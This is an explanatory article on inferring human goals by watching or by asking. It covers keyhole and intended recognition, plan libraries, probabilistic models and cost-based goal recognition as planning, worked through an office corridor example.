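# Inferring Human Goals by Watching versus Asking Clarifying Questions

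## Watching, asking and the terms used to compare them

Goal recognition is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this constantly, as when a passer-by holds a door for a neighbour whose arms are full, and researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the 1970s to build programs that can do it too. A program or robot meant to help someone can also ask a clarifying question, which is a question meant to find out which goal the person has. Watching doesn't disturb the person, but what they do may fit several goals at once. Asking usually gets a clearer answer, though it interrupts them.

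The research literature has many names for the two parties. The person with the goal may be called the actor, the agent or the speaker. Here, "user" means that person, and "observer" means the program, robot or other person trying to find out her goal by watching or questioning her.

Suppose a worker leaves her desk by the left-hand corridor. She may be heading for the printer, the kitchen or the exit. An assistant program with access to the corridor's sensors and her computer could release the document waiting in the print queue, switch on the coffee machine, or lock her screen and call the lift. Each of these would be a nuisance if she wanted one of the others. The printer, the kitchen and the exit are the assistant's candidate goals, meaning the goals it treats as possible.

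### Goals, plans and activities

A goal is the outcome the user is trying to bring about, such as having the printed pages in her hand. A plan is the structured set of actions she intends to take to reach it, such as sending the document, walking to the printer and collecting the pages. An activity is what she is doing at the moment, for instance walking, and the same activity can belong to many plans.

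In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) note that researchers have at one time or another used the term "plan recognition" for at least three different problems. The tutorial distinguishes these problems by their inputs and outputs.

| Task | Input | Output | Main difficulty | In the corridor |
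|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time | One label for each stretch of time | Noise in the readings | "Walking" |
| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of discrete symbols | A label, perhaps with a probability | Evidence that supports several rival hypotheses | "Printer" |
| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of discrete symbols | A structure of steps done and steps to come, traditionally with the goal | Fitting small observations into a larger pattern | "Has sent the document, is on her way to fetch it, will then collect the pages" |

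Given observations *o*, the three tasks are to estimate the probability of an activity, P(*a* | *o*), of a goal, P(*G* | *o*), and of a complete plan, P(*π* | *o*).

Goal and plan recognition start from symbols already extracted from the raw data. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how artificial agents predict one another's behaviour, therefore leaves out activity recognition and assumes that the observer can identify actions. This assumption is easy to meet on a computer, where clicks and commands arrive as separate events, but in a poorly lit corridor with one camera, identifying the actions can be much of the work.

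How much the observer needs to recognise depends on the help it offers. Knowing the goal is enough to justify switching on the coffee machine, but an assistant that wants to prepare the step after next needs to know the plan. A fourth term, "intent recognition", is common in the literature, but Geib advises against it in his part of the tutorial. Some philosophers use "intent" to mean a commitment to carrying out a plan, while others mean a mental state that combines a belief about what actions will achieve with a belief that one will do them. In military usage, it can mean what the senior officer wanted to happen.

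The classic definition of plan recognition, from *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978), covers both goal and plan. Given a sequence of actions by one actor, the observer has to infer the actor's goal and also "organize the action sequence in terms of a plan structure" that shows which actions serve which subgoals, and which subgoals serve the goal. The definition owes as much to psychology as to computing, since the researchers' system, BELIEVER, was a theory of how human observers understand what other people do. By this standard, an assistant that came up with "printer" would have done half the job, because it would also have to represent the walk as a means of collecting the pages. The definition leaves open whether the actor knows that anybody is watching, and whether she minds.

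### Keyhole and intended recognition

The names for that difference come from work on dialogue. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, started from the observation that people who put questions to a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they have left unstated. The system therefore has to recognise the user's plan before it can plan a helpful reply. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits the terms "keyhole" and "intended" recognition to these three authors and dates them to 1981. (Mirsky and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Kautz and Allen for the keyhole case, but Kautz's own credit settles where the word came from.)

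In keyhole recognition, the observer infers a user's goal or plan from actions the user takes without regard to the observer. The user may not know that anyone is watching, or may know and not care. In intended recognition, the user acts or speaks so that the observer will understand. According to Kautz, only in intended recognition can the observer assume that the user is "deliberately structuring his activities in order to make his intentions clear".

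That assumption makes an action much stronger evidence of a person's goal. Suppose the worker holds an empty cup up to the camera as she leaves. If the assistant assumes she wants to be understood, the only sensible explanation is that she is going to the kitchen. If she merely happens to be carrying the cup and has forgotten about the camera, it is weaker evidence, because people also carry cups to the printer.

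The range of plans that the observer should consider also changes. *Planning and plan recognition* explains that when both sides take it for granted that the observer is observing, the user may choose a plan she could not complete alone, because she counts on the observer to do its part. A keyhole observer can consider only plans she could carry out unaided. A document left unreleased in the queue is a reason to doubt that the worker is on her way to fetch it if she has never heard of the assistant, but not if she relies on the assistant to release documents for her.

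Later work added users who hinder recognition. Mirsky and colleagues call this the adversarial case, in which the actor is hostile to the inference of her plans and goals. The usual setting is security, where an intruder in a computer network chooses steps that leave few traces, so the observer can no longer assume that gaps in its record are accidental. But an actor can be hostile to the inference without wishing the observer harm. A worker leaving for a job interview, for example, might carry a sheet of paper past her manager's door so that she seems to be going to the printer. Researchers have also studied the problem from the actor's side. In deceptive path-planning, the task is to choose a route that hides the destination for as long as possible.

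A reply to a question belongs to intended recognition. When the assistant asks "Printer, kitchen or exit?" and the worker says "Printer", her answer is intended because she gives it so that the assistant will learn her goal, not because she uses words. A silent signal such as the raised cup can therefore also be intended, while a remark that the assistant overhears when she is on the telephone to a friend is keyhole evidence.

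An observer who asks still has to make inferences. Israel and Sidner (1981) point out in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that people in conversation depend on their partners to recognise their intentions, and that a speaker may simply state a goal and expect a response that meets it. If the assistant asks the worker where she is going, she may answer, "My meeting starts in five minutes." To use that answer, the assistant has to connect the meeting with the document in the queue and work out what she thinks the assistant can do to help. Israel and Sidner's model draws on the speaker's plan, her beliefs about the domain, and her beliefs about what the hearer can do.

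Asking a question also doesn't guarantee that the person will cooperate. She may lie, which puts the observer back in the adversarial case with her words as the evidence, or she may say whatever will make the assistant go away.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Footsteps and replies differ in kind, but an observer can weigh both with the same formula, which is Bayes' rule applied to goals:

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) P(G)

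Here *G* is one of the candidate goals and *O* is everything the observer has seen or heard. The prior, P(G), is the probability of the goal before this evidence. The likelihood, P(O | G), is the probability of the evidence if the user has that goal. The posterior, P(G | O), is the probability of the goal given the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate the posteriors, the observer multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the posteriors add up to one.

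To set the prior, the observer must know something about the user and her circumstances before she acts. Early logical methods could not use such knowledge. They looked for the smallest set of plans that would account for the actions, and Kautz concedes that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as likelier than others from the start. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, let the state of the world shift these probabilities. On their imaginary space station, a drop in the oxygen level makes it more likely that an operator will adopt the goal of raising it, and preparations for a spacewalk make it more likely that she will want more electrical power. In the office, the time of day affects the probability that the user wants the exit, and a document in the queue affects the probability that she wants the printer. The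 observer must count each such fact only once, either in the prior or in the evidence.

The likelihood runs in the opposite direction, from goal to behaviour. In this example, it is the probability that she would take the left-hand corridor if she wanted coffee. To estimate this, an observer needs a model of how people act on their goals. One source for such a model is a plan library, a stored description of the known ways to reach each candidate goal. Seeing her go left changes the probabilities of her possible goals only if some of those goals make that choice more likely than others. If only someone who wanted coffee would ever go that way, seeing her do so once is enough to identify her goal.

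The model also has to describe the world as the user believes it to be. Martha Pollack's *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers* criticises earlier models of plan inference in conversation for assuming that both parties have identical beliefs about the available actions, which often makes the inference fail. For example, the caretaker might move the printer to the other end of the building overnight, and the assistant might know this when the worker does not. If the assistant assumes she knows this too, it will conclude when she turns left that she cannot want the printer, and she will find an empty table where the printer used to be.

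Actions the user has not taken can also be evidence. In Goldman and colleagues' space station example, an operator opens an access panel and starts a generator. She would do this if she wanted more power, and also as a first step if she wanted more oxygen. If she then moves on to other things and the observer never sees her start the oxygen generator, power becomes the more likely explanation as time passes. An observer can draw this conclusion only if its model describes how a plan unfolds over time, because a list of observed actions cannot represent an overdue step. The worker who walks past the printer room without going in gives the assistant the same kind of evidence.

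Dividing by the sum assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Kautz notes that a Bayesian analysis makes this assumption implicitly, by treating the hypotheses as disjoint and exhaustive. If the worker is going to see a colleague, the assistant will still divide all of its belief among the printer, the kitchen and the exit, and may become nearly certain of a goal she does not have. The assumption also fails if she wants both coffee and her pages. Mirsky and colleagues still list users with more than one goal among the field's open challenges.

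When the evidence includes a reply, such as "Printer", the likelihood becomes the probability that the user would give that reply if she were actually going to the kitchen. This probability is very low if she is cooperative and has understood the question, so a one-word reply can outweigh the evidence from watching her walk a long way. Interpreting the reply requires a model of how she answers rather than how she walks, and this model can also be wrong.

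### Standards for comparing the two routes

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the observer's favoured goal is the true one. If the observer reports probabilities, a stricter test is whether goals it gives a certain probability turn out to be true about that often. Either figure means little without the list of candidate goals, because picking the right goal out of three is much easier than picking it out of thirty.

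An assistant that identifies the printer as the worker's goal only when she is already standing in front of it is perfectly accurate but too late to help her. Observers therefore typically try to recognise the goal as soon as possible, even though waiting would give them better evidence. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable actions* defines worst case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps a user can take before the observed part of her path reveals her goal. If sensors cover the whole office, this is the longest stretch that the routes to two different destinations share. The building's owner can shorten it by changing the layout and, where there are blind spots, by adding sensors. Asking a question can avoid the delay entirely, because the worker can answer before she starts walking.

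Burden is the time and attention that the observer takes from the user. Watching has its clearest advantage over asking here, and in some settings that advantage is decisive. For example, a computer game spoils its story if it stops to ask the player what she is trying to do. The burden of a question also depends on when it is asked. A short question hardly bothers a worker who is putting on her coat, but the same question annoys her when she is on the telephone.

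Watching and asking can both intrude on privacy. Sensors that follow the worker to the printer also record when she goes home, and in keyhole recognition she may not know that they exist. A question shows her what the assistant wants to know, and she can refuse to answer it. But her answer may reveal more than her walk would have. If she says "The exit, I have a hospital appointment", she gives a reason for leaving that no corridor sensor could detect.

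The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the observer does next. If the assistant switches on the coffee machine unnecessarily, it wastes a little electricity. If it prints a confidential document while the owner is in the kitchen, anyone can read the pages in the open tray. An assistant that makes its mistakes mostly about coffee can therefore be much more useful to her than an equally accurate one that makes them mostly about documents. This is also why a probability is more useful than a bare label, since a modest chance that she wants the printer may justify warming it up but be far too low to justify printing.

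## Matching actions to a library of known plans

A plan library, one source of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, lists one or more methods for achieving each goal and the steps in each method, some of which must come in a fixed order. Goldman and colleagues draw the library for their imaginary space station as a tree. The operator can achieve a goal by following any one of its branches, so she can increase the available power either by generating more or by using less. To carry out a method, she must complete every branch. Using less power, for instance, requires her to open access panel 2 and then shut off two experiments in either order. A step can itself be a goal with its own methods, so a library can have many levels.

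Plans can share steps. To generate more power, the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B. To generate more oxygen, she does the same and then starts the oxygen generator.

### The fewest plans that cover the actions

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a theory that an observer should explain the actions it has seen with the fewest possible top-level plans, meaning plans that are not steps in anything larger. Goldman and colleagues judge that this theory has framed the discussion of plan recognition ever since.

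Kautz illustrates the theory with a library of four such plans. In it, a hiker goes to the woods, and a hunter gets a gun and goes to the woods. A bank robber gets a gun and goes to a bank, and someone cashing a cheque just goes to a bank. Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. Ordinary logic can't yet narrow down the person's plan, because the library states that hunters get guns, not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, meaning that every step belongs to some top-level plan and the library lists all the plans it could belong to. The person must then be either hunting or robbing a bank.

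Now the person goes to a bank. A robbery would explain both actions, but so would a hunting trip and a cheque to cash. Kautz adds a second assumption, that all the actions belong to the same top-level plan unless there is reason to believe otherwise, so the observer concludes that it is watching a robbery. If it later learns that the person is not robbing the bank, it switches to the smallest remaining explanation, which has two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque.

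When several explanations tie for the smallest, the observer may conclude whatever they have in common. In the office, the library might list making tea and making coffee as two ways of making a hot drink. If the worker fills the kettle, the assistant can't tell which drink she wants, but both explanations include a hot drink and a cup, so it can already put out a cup.

Kautz also considers a cruder rule, which would label anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank a robber. This rule gives no answer until every step has been observed, whereas the usual reason for recognising a plan is to predict the remaining steps. It would also mislabel a hunter who cashes a cheque on his way to the woods. The 1986 theory also leads to the conclusion that the hunter is a robber, but allows that conclusion to be retracted.

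The theory cannot rank explanations that use the same number of plans. When only the gun has been observed, hunting and robbery tie at one plan each, even though hunters far outnumber bank robbers. Counting plans can also mislead when the numbers differ. Suppose that on a given day one adult in 20 goes hunting, one in 10 cashes a cheque and one in 100,000 robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one adult in 200 does both. People who do both are then 500 times as common as bank robbers, but the theory selects robbery because it requires only one plan.

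### Weighing explanations by probability

Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, replaced counting plans with calculating their probabilities. Their program stores facts about the world and uses rules to turn the relevant ones into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every setting of the variables that point to it. Evaluating the network shows which plans are most probable. Each extra plan multiplies an explanation's prior probability by another number below one, so the explanation with fewer plans is still preferred when all plans are about equally common. A larger explanation can be more probable if the smaller one includes a plan as rare as bank robbery.

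Robert Goldman also worked on the 1999 model, and in presenting it he criticised both this line of work and Kautz and Allen's because neither could represent an overdue step. The 1999 model can, because it follows the operator from one action to the next. The operator first adopts some goals and picks a method for each. Those choices determine her pending set, which contains every step she could take next. When she takes one of these steps, it leaves the set, and any steps that depended on it enter. She then chooses again from the updated set. PHATT, a recogniser by Christopher Geib and Goldman, is based on this account of execution.

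To recognise goals, the observer runs the process backwards. It finds every explanation, meaning every combination of goals and methods under which the operator could have produced the observed sequence, and gives each explanation *E* a weight:

w(E) = P(goals in E) × P(methods in E | goals in E) × 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/nₜ

Here n₁ is the number of steps pending when she chose her first action, n₂ the number when she chose her second, and so on. These fractions are based on the assumption that she is equally likely to take any pending step. Goldman and colleagues say this simplification is easy to replace. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that contain it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

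Since one explanation can contain several goals, the calculation now works for a worker who wants both coffee and her pages. On the space station, an operator who opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature must want to raise the temperature, because nothing else in this library involves checking it. She must also want more power, more oxygen or both, and each of those goals has a probability of 0.66. The two probabilities add up to more than one because she can want both. The drawback of allowing several goals is the number of explanations, which can reach the thousands after a handful of actions.

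### Evidence from a step not taken

With a pending set, the observer can assign a number to an overdue step. In the worked example from Goldman and colleagues, the operator opens panel 1, starts generator B, checks the temperature and raises the thermostat, but never starts the oxygen generator.

| Latest action seen | Probability that she wants more power | Probability that she wants more oxygen |
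|---|---|---|
| Starts generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Checks the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raises the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The effect comes from the fractions in the formula. Suppose two operators have both started generator B and want warmer air, but one also wants more power and the other more oxygen. The operator who wants power has finished with the generator, so her only remaining next step is to check the temperature, which she does with probability 1. The operator who wants oxygen could also start the oxygen generator, so she checks the temperature with probability ½. The same probabilities apply when the thermostat goes up. The two explanations were equally likely after the second action, but after the fourth the one with power is four times as likely.

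How much a missing step should count depends on how people order their work. In this model, a worker who always sends documents before lunch and fetches them afterwards will look like someone with no interest in the printer. The calculation also assumes that the observer would have seen the step, so a broken sensor on the oxygen generator would produce the same table. Goldman and colleagues mention a variant in which a step becomes more likely the longer it has been pending, so a long absence would count for even more.

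### The observer's own actions

An assistant that helps while it watches changes the record of actions it is interpreting. Goldman and colleagues show what can go wrong using a library of two plans labelled with letters, which an office example can illustrate. Suppose a worker might want to print a report, answer her mail, or both. Each goal has a 50% chance beforehand, independent of the other. Both plans begin with her unlocking her computer. To print the report, she then opens it and presses "print". To answer her mail, she then opens the mail program.

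Once she unlocks the computer, three equally likely possibilities remain: she wants only to print, only to answer mail, or to do both. The probability that she wants to print is therefore ⅔, and so is the probability that she wants to answer mail. If she then opens the report, she certainly wants to print. The probability that she wants to answer mail falls to ⅓, because someone who wanted to do both would have been equally likely to open the mail first.

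Suppose instead that the assistant opens the report for her. If it treats this as her action, it will become certain that she wants to print, based only on its own guess. Goldman and colleagues prevent this with a rule from Judea Pearl's theory of causal interventions. When the observer performs an action, the model cuts the links from the user's goals to that action, so the action is no longer evidence about them. The probability that she wants to print stays at ⅔. The action's effects remain in the model, so pressing "print" becomes a possible next step, with a probability of ½.

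### Learning the probabilities from play

In these examples, Goldman and colleagues treat all goals as equally likely and all methods as equally likely. A working system needs more accurate probabilities, and observed behaviour is one source of them. Albrecht, Zukerman and Nicholson (1998), in *Bayesian Models for Keyhole Plan Recognition in an Adventure Game*, estimated them from records of people playing a Multi-User Dungeon, a shared online adventure game with thousands of possible actions and locations.

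The researchers used dynamic belief networks, which are Bayesian networks that repeat the same variables at each moment and link each moment to the next. A player's latest action and location can therefore change the estimated probability of each goal. The researchers built several networks that differed in how fully they represented the relations between actions, locations and goals, and estimated the probabilities from observed play. This training worked even when the records were incomplete, sparse or noisy. They then compared how well the networks predicted a player's current goal, next action and next location.

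They report "a high degree of predictive accuracy". They also made the most promising networks faster by simplifying them, without significantly changing how accurately the networks predicted goals. This was encouraging for keyhole recognition, because the players were pursuing their own goals in a world far larger than the space station, and nobody had to stop them to ask about those goals. But a network trained this way learns how people pursue the goals in its records, so it has no basis for recognising a goal that none of the recorded players had.

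### Hierarchies that a planner can use

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) note that library methods such as PHATT and its 2016 successor SLIM have received less attention in recent years. They say these methods are hard to apply widely because the observer has to enumerate the plans in the library, and because the library doesn't fully describe what each action requires or how it changes the world.

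A hierarchical task network, or HTN, supplies that description. It still breaks goals down into steps, but it also states the conditions and effects of every basic action. A planning program can then generate plans from it as needed and discard impossible ones, such as a plan for soup in which the cook chops an onion she hasn't picked up. Daniel Höller and colleagues used HTNs for recognition in 2018. They altered the task description so that any valid plan had to contain the observed actions in the right order, then used a planner to check whether a given goal could still be reached. The result for each goal was only yes or no, so there was again no way to rank the goals that remained possible.

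Zhang and colleagues add probabilities to plan matching. They assume that the user breaks her goal down into basic actions, favouring methods that take less effort, then carries out those actions in some permissible order. The observer sees some or all of them. Adding up the probabilities of every possible course of events would take too long, so for each goal the program compares the best course it can find that includes the observed actions with the best it can find when it ignores them. If the two are about equally probable, the observed actions are unsurprising for someone with that goal.

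This comparison can reverse the older method's result. Suppose the worker takes a corridor that is a detour to the kitchen but the only way to the exit, which is still further away. The 2018 method selects the kitchen because that goal has the shortest plan containing the observed steps. The 2026 model can rank the exit higher, because someone who wanted coffee would probably have taken the shorter route.

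The main test was a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 possible goals. The table gives the results when the observer saw every action up to a certain point.

| Share of the actions seen | Höller and colleagues' answer correct | Zhang and colleagues' top answer correct | True goal among Zhang and colleagues' five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
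| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 100.0% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that their program does better when it can return three or five goals, but the 2018 method returns only one, so the fair comparison is between single answers. On single answers, the new program does better early, when help is most useful, and worse later. The researchers attribute the later results to the test data, which came from planners that always take the most efficient course, as the older method assumes. The new program is also slower, taking 23.9 seconds per case compared with 5.1 for the older method. A second test, on a standard benchmark called Monroe, also used computer-generated plans, so neither test shows how the program would perform with people, who forget things and change their minds.

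### When the true goal is missing

Kautz is frank about what his method requires. The observer must have complete knowledge of the domain, and the user must carry out correct plans of a type that the library already contains. He recommends the method for stereotypical behaviour and not for "truly unique and idiosyncratic behavior". An observer could instead build new plans by chaining together the conditions and effects of actions, but Kautz feared that this would give it an infinite number of plans to consider. (Later methods do without a library by having a planner work out how well the actions serve each goal.)

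The logical theory fails badly when the library is incomplete. Suppose a man fetches his gun to have it repaired, but the library has no plan for repairing a gun. Because the observer assumes the library is complete, it deduces with certainty that he is either hunting or robbing a bank. If he then stops at the bank, the observer concludes that he is robbing it, so the extra evidence has moved it further from the truth.

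Probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose the space station operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B because an inspector wants to see it running, and then turns to the thermostat. The library has no plan for inspections, so the observer's belief that she wants more power rises from 0.64 to 0.83, as before. Her actions after starting the generator count against the oxygen goal but aren't evidence that she wants power. As with the worker who was going to see a colleague, the observer can only move its belief to another listed goal.

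Goldman and colleagues offer a partial remedy by letting the library mark some actions as things people do for their own sake. Operators with nothing else to do often glance at the temperature. If the library allows for this, the observer no longer has to conclude from a glance that the operator wants to make the station warmer, and can weigh the two explanations by their prior probabilities. The designer could treat starting the generator in the same way, but would have to decide in advance how often people start generators for reasons the library doesn't list.

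A single action that doesn't fit can make recognition fail even when the library contains the true goal. Zhang and colleagues altered a record of a cook making spaghetti carbonara, which the 2018 method had recognised correctly. When they inserted a step where the cook adds milk to a second pan, the method's output was that the cook was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted a step that put spaghetti in a third pan, it produced no explanation. In their own model, an unexplained action lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out. They couldn't test this on the altered records because they had no planner that could insert stray actions into a plan.

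A goal can also be left out of the comparison even when it is in the library. To save time, Zhang and colleagues' program calculates probabilities for at most the first five goals for which the planner finds a plan that fits the actions. When the program was given only a fifth of the actions in the kitchen test, the true goal was not among those candidates in more than three-quarters of cases.

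## Scoring goals by how well the actions serve them

An observer with a planning program can work out how to reach each goal as needed, so it doesn't need a library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, describe recognition as planning in reverse, because the recogniser starts with actions and looks for the goal. Instead of a library, their observer has a model of the world that gives the starting situation and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

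The observer still needs a list of candidate goals, so it will fail to recognize that a worker is going to see a colleague if that goal isn't on the list, just as an observer with a library would. A worker who wants both coffee and her pages is easier to handle, because the designer can add "coffee and pages" to the list as one more goal and the planner works out the combined trip. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the user and observer both know the starting situation, so moving the printer overnight would mislead this observer too.

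### From a yes or no to a cost difference

The 2009 method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. To check this, the observer turns the observations into extra goals and compares the best plan for the original goal alone with the best plan that also achieves the extra ones. If the two plans are equally good, the goal stays. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, someone starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees her go from A to B and later from F to G. Some of the shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but none of the shortest routes to C do, so the observer drops C.

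This test fails as soon as the user does anything inefficient. Ramírez and Geffner later gave the example of a walker crossing an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations. Her path isn't part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method rejects all six, including the one she eventually reaches.

Their remedy, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), was to score each goal by a cost difference:

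Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Here c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal *G* that contains the observed actions in order, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Δ is negative when reaching *G* without the observed actions would cost the user more, and positive when those actions add to the cost.

An ordinary planner can calculate both costs. The observer adds a marker that switches on in its model of the world once the user has performed all the observed actions in order. It then runs the planner twice for each goal, once requiring the marker to be on at the end and once requiring it to be off.

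On the grid, a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. After six steps, the shortest walk to destination A that includes those steps has length about 11.2, compared with 8.1 for the shortest walk that doesn't, so Δ is about 3.2. For destination C, Δ is 0.8, which makes C more likely than A. The most likely destinations are A, B and C up to the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E, the true destination, after the eleventh.

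### From the cost difference to a probability

To use Bayes' rule, the observer has to turn each cost difference into a likelihood. Ramírez and Geffner's definitions lead to this formula:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The derivation begins with the assumption that a user is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is the rationality parameter. Each extra unit of cost therefore multiplies a plan's probability by the same factor, which is about 0.37 when β is 1. A user with a high β almost always takes the cheapest plan, while one with a β near zero hardly cares about cost. (Researchers use the same rule to infer how much a user values different outcomes, rather than which goal she is pursuing.)

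Strictly, the probability of the observed actions is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that contain them. Ramírez and Geffner replace this sum with its largest term, which belongs to the cheapest such plan. They do the same for the plans that don't contain the actions:

P(O | G) = k × exp(−β c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = k × exp(−β c(G, not O))

The user either performs the observed actions or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to one, which determines *k*. Dividing the first expression by the sum of both and simplifying gives the formula above.

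Keeping only the largest term can distort the result. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for best, and the observed actions belong to only one of them. Adding up the plans would give the actions a probability of ¼, but the formula gives ½ because it compares only the best plan that includes the actions with the best plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and say the approximation is reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plan of each kind is unique.

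### The corridor scene in numbers

The assistant sees the worker take the left-hand corridor. Suppose five paces count as one unit of effort, the three goals are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1.

| Goal | Cheapest route using the left-hand corridor | Cheapest route avoiding it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
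| Exit | 18 | 14 | +4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The left-hand corridor is the shortest route to the printer by two units, so someone who wanted the printer would go left 88% of the time. The kitchen is equally far either way, so someone who wanted coffee would go left half the time. Going left adds four units to the trip to the exit, so someone going home would do it only about 1.8% of the time.

Dividing each likelihood by their total, 1.40, gives the posteriors. Going left is no more typical of someone who wants coffee than going right, but the kitchen's probability still rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36, because the exit has lost almost all of its probability.

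The result depends on β:

| β | Printer | Kitchen | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

When β is 0.1, the assistant learns little from the worker's choice of corridor, because it assumes she barely minds a detour. Raising β above 5 would change almost nothing, because even a perfectly efficient worker who wanted coffee would go left half the time. The probability that she wants the kitchen therefore stays at a third until the assistant gets more evidence.

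The right β also depends on the unit of cost. If the assistant counted single paces, every Δ would be five times as large, and β would have to be 0.2 to give the same probabilities. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, tried several values on maps where the shortest routes cost hundreds of units. The probabilities tended to be 0 or 1 when β was 1 and were nearly equal when it was 0.01, so the researchers settled on 0.1. A worker who dawdles or gets lost needs a lower β than her more efficient colleagues, so one value may not suit everyone in the office.

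Priors can matter as much as β. If it is the usual time for coffee, the assistant might give the kitchen a prior of 0.6 and the other goals 0.2 each. With β at 1, the kitchen would have a probability of 0.63 and the printer 0.37. Yet Meneguzzi and Pereira report in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021) that virtually no method in the literature uses such knowledge, and that researchers assume equal priors instead.

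### Cheaper formulas for route-finding

Ramírez and Geffner's method can be slow. In one of their 2010 tests, the observer had to identify which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. When it saw a tenth of the actions, a planner that found the exact costs took about 20 minutes per problem. The true word was always among the top candidates, but on average six words tied for first. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took only 53 seconds, but its costs were rougher, and the true word never ranked first. An observer following someone in real time would also have to repeat the calculation after every new action.

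For journeys, Masters and Sardina found a shortcut. Route-finding software can easily find the shortest route through a set of points, but it has no standard way to find the shortest route that misses at least one of them. They therefore replace the cost of the cheapest route without the observations with the cost of the cheapest route of any kind:

Δ₁ = c(G, O) − c(G)

The observer can calculate c(G) for every destination before the user sets off. Ramírez and Geffner suggested this difference in 2009 but later rejected it in favour of Δ.

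Masters and Sardina prove that Δ₁ equals Δ unless every optimal route to the destination contains the observations. If at least one optimal route leaves them out, the best route without them is also optimal overall, so the two formulas agree. If every optimal route contains them, Δ is negative but Δ₁ is zero. Even then, both formulas rank the goals in the same order if the priors are equal and the observations would be a detour on the way to every other destination.

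The corridor scene doesn't meet this condition. Every shortest route to the printer uses the left-hand corridor, but so does one of the shortest routes to the kitchen. The shortcut calculation therefore gives both goals a difference of 0 and a posterior of 0.49, leaving 0.02 for the exit, so the assistant no longer has a reason to prefer the printer to the kitchen.

Masters and Sardina doubt that this is much of a loss. They describe a passenger who boards a Circle Line train on the London Underground at Edgware Road and is still on it at Great Portland Street. She may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, which lie further along the line in that order. The original formula favours King's Cross because going the other way round the circle would lengthen that journey the most. Masters and Sardina question whether this is a valid reason to think she will get off there.

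The objection is weaker than it looks, because the original formula gives the stations nearly equal likelihoods when the alternatives are all very long. At β = 1, detours of 10 and 20 units both give likelihoods above 0.9999. In the office the likelihoods differ widely, as they should, because someone who wants the printer has a motive to go left and someone who wants coffee doesn't. The shortcut can't represent that motive, because Δ₁ is never negative and so no likelihood can exceed ½.

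Masters and Sardina's second shortcut uses only the user's starting point *s* and her present location *n*:

Δ₂ = c(n, G) − c(s, G)

This works because the distance she has already walked is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. Suppose the worker is at the far end of the left-hand corridor, four units from her desk. The remaining distances are 6 to the printer, 11 to the kitchen and 14 to the exit. Subtracting each goal's distance from the desk gives −4, −4 and 0, each four less than under Δ₁.

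The goals stay in the same order, but their probabilities change. With β at 1, the posteriors become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so the exit rises from 0.02 to 0.20 without any new evidence. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the priors are equal. If the exit were three times as likely as each of the other goals beforehand, Δ₂ would rank it first and Δ₁ would rank it last. An assistant that needs probabilities can avoid both problems by adding the four units back.

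The second shortcut also requires the user's location to reveal everything that affects the rest of her journey. Masters and Sardina give the example of a driver who sets out with 10 litres of petrol and needs 8 to reach one destination but 12 to reach the other. She has to stop for petrol to reach the further one, so the cost of reaching her present location depends on her goal and no longer cancels out. Other tasks often break this condition. In a kitchen with only one glass, someone who drops it and then takes out the milk can't be about to drink a glass of milk, but an observer that considers only the last action won't rule that goal out.

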